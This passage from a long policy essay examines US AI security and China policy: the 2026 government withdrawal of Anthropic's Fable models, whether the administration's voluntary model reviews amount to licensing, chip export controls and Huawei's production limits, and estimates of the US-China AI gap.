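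Ten days later, before the framework existed, the government forced Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, off the market. Most of what is known about the episode comes from press reports, which Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* assembled into a timeline a week afterwards.

The Commerce Department and CAISI had reportedly tested Fable before its release, and Anthropic was "not told not to deploy". Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal flaws in some code. Anthropic and an independent security expert considered the finding minor, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a call with officials. The government then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models for all users.

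After Anthropic objected, Trump approved export controls, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly said, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Americans also lost access to the models, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

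The government's motive is still disputed. Amazon's finding may have genuinely alarmed officials, but they were already annoyed that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos without telling them, including to a South Korean telecoms company they believed had ties to China. Anthropic was also still fighting the Pentagon in court. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the models returned on 1 July.

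### Whether voluntary testing became licensing

On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Adam Conner, argues that these steps amount to licensing, because officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have the model. Congress has not explicitly given them that power. What happened to Anthropic also gives companies a reason to cooperate.

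The Center for American Progress leans left, but the argument has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls a prediction its writer made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would really be involuntary. In mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

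The government denies that it licenses models. The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to Daily, Halse and colleagues' *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Both statements came before the action against Anthropic. In August an official still called the framework voluntary, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

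The denial is accurate about the order, but the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power that the disclaimer does not limit. A developer can decline the voluntary review and still lose the right to offer its model. The critics' case rests mainly on two companies over a few weeks, and the claim that OpenAI agreed out of fear of being treated like Anthropic is an inference. Even so, "licensing" fairly describes what happened to those two companies that summer.

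It was also a poor form of licensing. An ordinary licence comes with published criteria, a timetable and some way to appeal. The government had reportedly tested Fable without telling Anthropic to hold it back, but that gave Anthropic no protection. Sullivan's point about uncertainty and caution applies equally to a company deciding whether to release a model.

The finished framework did little to reduce the uncertainty. The administration planned to show its details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. Exempting them makes sense if they are weak, but nobody can recall a model's weights once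 its developer has published them.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the rules cover them.

### The cost of tighter security

The main objection to guarding AI more closely is that secrecy slows research and concentrates power. Scientists build on one another's published methods, and outside researchers find faults that a company has missed or does not want to discuss. The US government has classified nuclear research, but doing the same for AI could mean blocking papers before publication, which American free speech law makes difficult.

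Restricting access can also hurt people who protect computer systems. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, urged the administration to restore Fable, arguing that its removal harmed defenders more than it harmed attackers. A secret list of trusted partners also lets officials grant access as a favour. Conner imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the Democrats. Without published rules, outsiders would struggle to detect this. The Congressional Research Service warns that government reviews could attract attackers by collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems.

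However, theft of model weights is irreversible, and the company bears only part of the harm. If a hostile state used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the losses would fall on people who had no say in the laboratory's security budget. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore probably spend too little on protection, which is a good reason for the government to help.

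Securing the weights of a closed model does little to hinder outside scientists, who can still study it through the company's service. Restricting methods or access hinders them much more. Help with staff vetting and data centre security is therefore easier to justify than secret release rules, although it will do little to stop a rival from collecting a model's answers as a paying customer.

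## Keeping the American lead over China

In September 2022, two years before the memorandum, Ignatius wrote a column titled *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* It drew on a new report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Eric Schmidt chaired the group and paid for the report. Ignatius later spoke at the group's AI Expo.

SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* warned that without "targeted action" the United States was unlikely to close its growing technology gaps with China. Besides AI, SCSP was worried about quantum computing, 5G networks and synthetic biology. If America lost, it said, China could capture trillions of dollars from new technologies, bring American allies under its influence, cut off supplies of microelectronics and annex Taiwan. Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman who advised Schmidt, told Ignatius,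 "If we continue on the current path, we lose." SCSP was milder in places, calling a losing scenario "plausible".

Ignatius passed on the warning without fully accepting it. He wrote that such scenarios "might overstate the extent of China's advantage", and mentioned China's slowing growth, worsening demographics and clumsy intervention in its technology sector. He also noted critics' view that Schmidt was promoting his own industry, since public money would go to companies as profitable as Google. He concluded that it was "hard to say" whether America was losing, but that the report was a useful reminder of the consequences of losing. He had sounded surer in an earlier column, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The US Is Losing Its ‘Sputnik Moment’ To China*. His evidence in that column included Chinese victories in an AI contest for detecting objects.

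SCSP had described a country that needed to catch up, but in October 2024 Sullivan told the War College that America risked squandering a "hard-earned lead". Both views can be right, because SCSP was looking at several technologies and Sullivan mainly at AI. OpenAI also released ChatGPT two months after the column, and American companies led the boom that followed. Both accounts call for more government effort, which its supporters can argue for whether the country is ahead or behind.

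### As large a lead as possible

Sullivan congratulated SCSP on its report at the start of a speech on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies that many others depend on, such as advanced processors and memory chips.

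Chips matter so much in this theory because an advantage in them carries over into AI, and from there into weapons, medicine and industry. Sullivan wanted to sustain the lead by investing at home, attracting foreign scientists, keeping technology from competitors and working with allies. By 2024 he was also stressing electricity, telling the War College that the country risked falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power in the next few years. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

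Three weeks after the 2022 speech, the administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Ben Buchanan, then a White House adviser on AI, explains the origins of these controls in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. A few officials who arrived in 2021 were convinced that computing power would decide who had the best AI. Research from 2020 had shown that models improved predictably as developers used more computing power in training. In public, the officials justified the controls by citing the chips' use in nuclear weapons work and code-breaking, a reason that didn't depend on a forecast about AI.

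The controls applied to chips above a technical threshold, which was difficult to set. The 2022 threshold depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, could slow that connection and keep selling China chips with much the same processing power. In 2023 the administration switched to a measure of computing power relative to a chip's size. Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, came after that. Buchanan wishes both changes had come sooner.

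Sullivan's policy was less sweeping than "as large of a lead as possible" suggests. In another interview, ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he said that cutting China off completely would have provoked severe retaliation. He also wanted to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and he needed the cooperation of allies and American companies. Washington could have restricted chipmaking tools through a rule that extends American export law to foreign products with American content, but it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese instead. Sullivan concedes that China got more equipment as a result. He believes coercing allies does serious long-term harm, but admits, "I can't prove that."

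### What the memorandum ordered

On chips, Biden's 2024 memorandum mainly ordered agencies to find and reduce weak points in the supply chain, and did not create the existing chip controls. It added more on people and electricity than on chips.

The White House made it a national security priority to help foreigners with AI skills enter and work in the country lawfully. It told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal powers to bring them in quickly, with appropriate vetting. By 22 January 2025 the national security adviser had to convene agencies to "explore" faster visa processing for applicants in sensitive technologies, including by sending fewer of them for extra security review. By 22 April the president's economic advisers had to analyse the market for AI talent, and the National Economic Council had to assess what gave American AI companies their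 advantage. The memorandum could not raise the legal limits on visas and green cards, which Congress sets. Sullivan asked Congress to offer more green cards to science and engineering graduates.

The White House chief of staff's office had to coordinate faster permits for data centres, clean power plants, transmission lines and fibre cables. This order had no deadline, and state and local governments control many of the permits. The Energy Department had until 22 April 2025 to start a pilot project on training and running frontier-scale AI with computing and data spread over several sites.

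For allies, the memorandum encouraged investment in foreign as well as American AI technology. Sullivan also announced that a separate policy would soon govern worldwide exports of the most advanced chips.

In an economic statement the same day, the White House attributed the American lead to innovative companies, talent, chip design, capital markets and abundant computing power. A president's orders to federal agencies affect most of these only indirectly. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) ranks reviving the inflow of foreign talent as the most important step for American technology, which suggests that the problem Biden's officials identified remains.

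### Whether the controls help Huawei

Sullivan writes in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, that Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top priority, and spent heavily on them, before Washington considered the chip controls. He is responding to a common objection that the controls push China to build its own chip industry.

That answers only half of the objection, because China's AI companies did not necessarily share their government's preference for Chinese chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the research group Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they could get them, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Controls therefore give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, customers it might not otherwise have.

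Huawei's larger problem is that it cannot make enough chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the computing power of its output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. So far, the controls have held back Huawei's production more than they have helped its sales. The balance could change in the 2030s if Huawei succeeds in stacking circuits vertically. That technique should reach its AI chips in 2030.

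China can also retaliate. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many other components, and Sullivan admits that the Biden administration knew of this weakness and did too little about it. After Trump imposed tariffs of 145 per cent in 2025, China used its control of rare earths against the United States, and Sullivan says Washington had to back down. He thinks this vindicates his narrower approach. The episode gives his view some support, but tariffs that high threatened trade in almost everything, so it is a poor guide to how China would have responded to tougher chip controls alone.

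### The bet on frontier models

Six weeks after the memorandum, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a different criticism. *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024) argued that Biden was staking most of the country's AI strategy on uncertain forecasts about large frontier models. It called for equal effort on narrow models, which solve problems in one field, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system. Sullivan had used the same work, which did not come from a frontier model, to show at the War College how fast AI was moving.

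Events have favoured the memorandum's bet. By September 2026 the best closed models, whose weights companies don't release, could handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The experts who told Sullivan that progress had levelled off, or soon would, were wrong. Spreading the bet would still have been sensible in 2024, when nobody knew they were wrong.

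Sullivan has since moved somewhat towards his critics. He told ChinaTalk that AI strategy contained "a lot of hidden assumptions" about how quickly very powerful systems would arrive. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of his 2026 essay with Feldman, he recommends planning for the most likely future and then testing each policy against more dangerous ones.

Buchanan shares the bet on frontier models but thinks inventing them is not enough. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power "buys us time", but that a country gets no credit for that time if it wastes it. He compares AI with the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War and Germany used far more effectively at the start of the Second. Sullivan had given much the same warning at the War College in 2024.

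This is an argument for the memorandum's orders on adoption and against judging the lead by models alone. Sullivan took it further in 2026, arguing that America had concentrated on breakthroughs while China concentrated on production and widespread use. His example, batteries, is a strong one, since China makes more than 70 per cent of lithium-ion batteries, but it doesn't show that China is ahead in using AI. Neither Sullivan nor Buchanan gives figures comparing the two countries' armed forces.

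### Racing China and talking to it

If both governments believe that the loser of an AI race loses everything, delaying a model by a month for a safety test can seem too risky. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that such thinking could lead to conflict, and that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning means. Biden's officials gave this worry some support when they privately told Axios that they calculated every move to keep China from winning, and that basically nothing else mattered.

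Sullivan argued publicly that the United States and China should compete and talk at the same time. Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to a dialogue on AI risk, and experts from both governments met in Geneva the following May. Sullivan told the War College that talking helped each side understand the risks and correct misperceptions, but did not lessen American concern about China's use of AI for repression and misinformation. Biden and Xi met later in 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Just before leaving office, Sullivan urged Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

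He also argues that a technological lead gives Washington more leverage in such talks. It might, but Beijing could equally see a proposal from the leading country as an attempt to keep China behind. The talks produced modest results under Biden. The nuclear pledge was worth having, but it didn't require either side to slow its work on AI, and outsiders would find it very hard to check. Agreements on AI models would be even harder to check, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily tell what a data centre is training.

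By 2026 Sullivan had largely given up the idea of a race to a finish line. "This contest has no end date", he wrote in *The Tech High Ground*, and its purpose was not simply to beat China. That leaves less reason to skip a safety test to finish first, but it also means neither side has a good moment to slow down.

### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on what the analyst compares. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match closed models' scores. Mozilla used an index from Epoch AI and made its own estimate from the length of tasks that models can complete. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, looked at hardware. They estimated a Huawei site's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling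 equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out what was probably inside.

| Comparison | Date (2026) | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) and the best closed models | 3 December | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) and the best closed models | 3 December | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index | 1 September | About 4 months on average | Mozilla |
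| Open-weight and closed models by length of task | September | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Computing power of Huawei's and Nvidia's chip output | 24 September | About 25 times | Somala and Bye |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre and Colossus 2, the world's largest | 12 November | About 14 times | Cottier and Bye |

Raschka's 93-day gap between the leading closed models, which are American, and the leading open-weight model, which is Chinese, partly reflects the difference between open and closed models, not just the difference between the countries. Amazon's open-weight model is also American, and it trails by almost twice as long. The comparison also leaves out anything that companies in either country have built but not released.

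Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it is a mistake to use one set of tests for all models, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. If two models both score nearly full marks on an old test, the test can't show which is better. They believe that DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, did almost no economically valuable work, but that the Chinese models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

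The hardware figures are rough. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but their range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. That would give it about 3 to 12 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

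A count of data centres in China also omits the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts this at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity and not far below Colossus 2's. Export controls that keep chips out of China do not necessarily stop Chinese companies from using them over the internet.

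Rented computing is one reason Chinese models are only months behind American ones despite a huge gap in hardware. Another is that companies can choose how to divide their chips between training models, trying out ideas and serving customers. A company short of chips can concentrate them on training one strong model and serve fewer people. It can also learn from published research, or train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. The shortage then limits how many copies of the model can run at once more than it limits the model's benchmark scores. For an intelligence agency that wants thousands of copies reading intercepted messages, that limit would matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

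Forecasts disagree on whether the gap will shrink or grow. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap would shrink if both rates held. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. China's greatest advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think its vast power construction programme could help it narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but Huawei still has too few of them.

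A lead of three or four months is shorter than the time the memorandum gave its working group on buying AI just to make recommendations. If an agency takes a year to approve an American model, that model may by then be weaker than a Chinese one that anyone can download. This makes Buchanan's point about adoption more pressing than it was in 2024.

### Chip sales under Trump

The export policy that Sullivan promised at the War College became the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control sales of advanced AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration scrapped it that May. According to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, complained that the rule restricted the spread of American technology. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recounts that Sacks also justified chip exports to the United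 Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in terms of winning the AI race.

Sullivan shared part of that aim. He told Axios in January 2025 that the investor Marc Andreessen had made "a very fair point" in arguing that AI applications around the world should run on American technology rather than another country's. Sullivan and Sacks differed over how much control Washington should keep to achieve this.

Sales to China itself are a harder case. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is less powerful than the company's best but much more powerful than the old rules allowed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026, a hypothetical figure, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

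Sullivan's case against selling Nvidia's chips to China is stronger than the case for it. As long as Huawei cannot make enough chips, most of Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power instead of displacing Huawei's. The best argument for selling is that Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia have less reason to help Huawei improve its products, which would be persuasive if Huawei had chips it could not sell. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan describes relaxing the controls as "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" that America and its allies have. He still favours the "small yard" with a "high fence", and he accuses the administration of undermining cooperation with allies, on whom controls over chipmaking tools depend. The essay contains no proposal for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.
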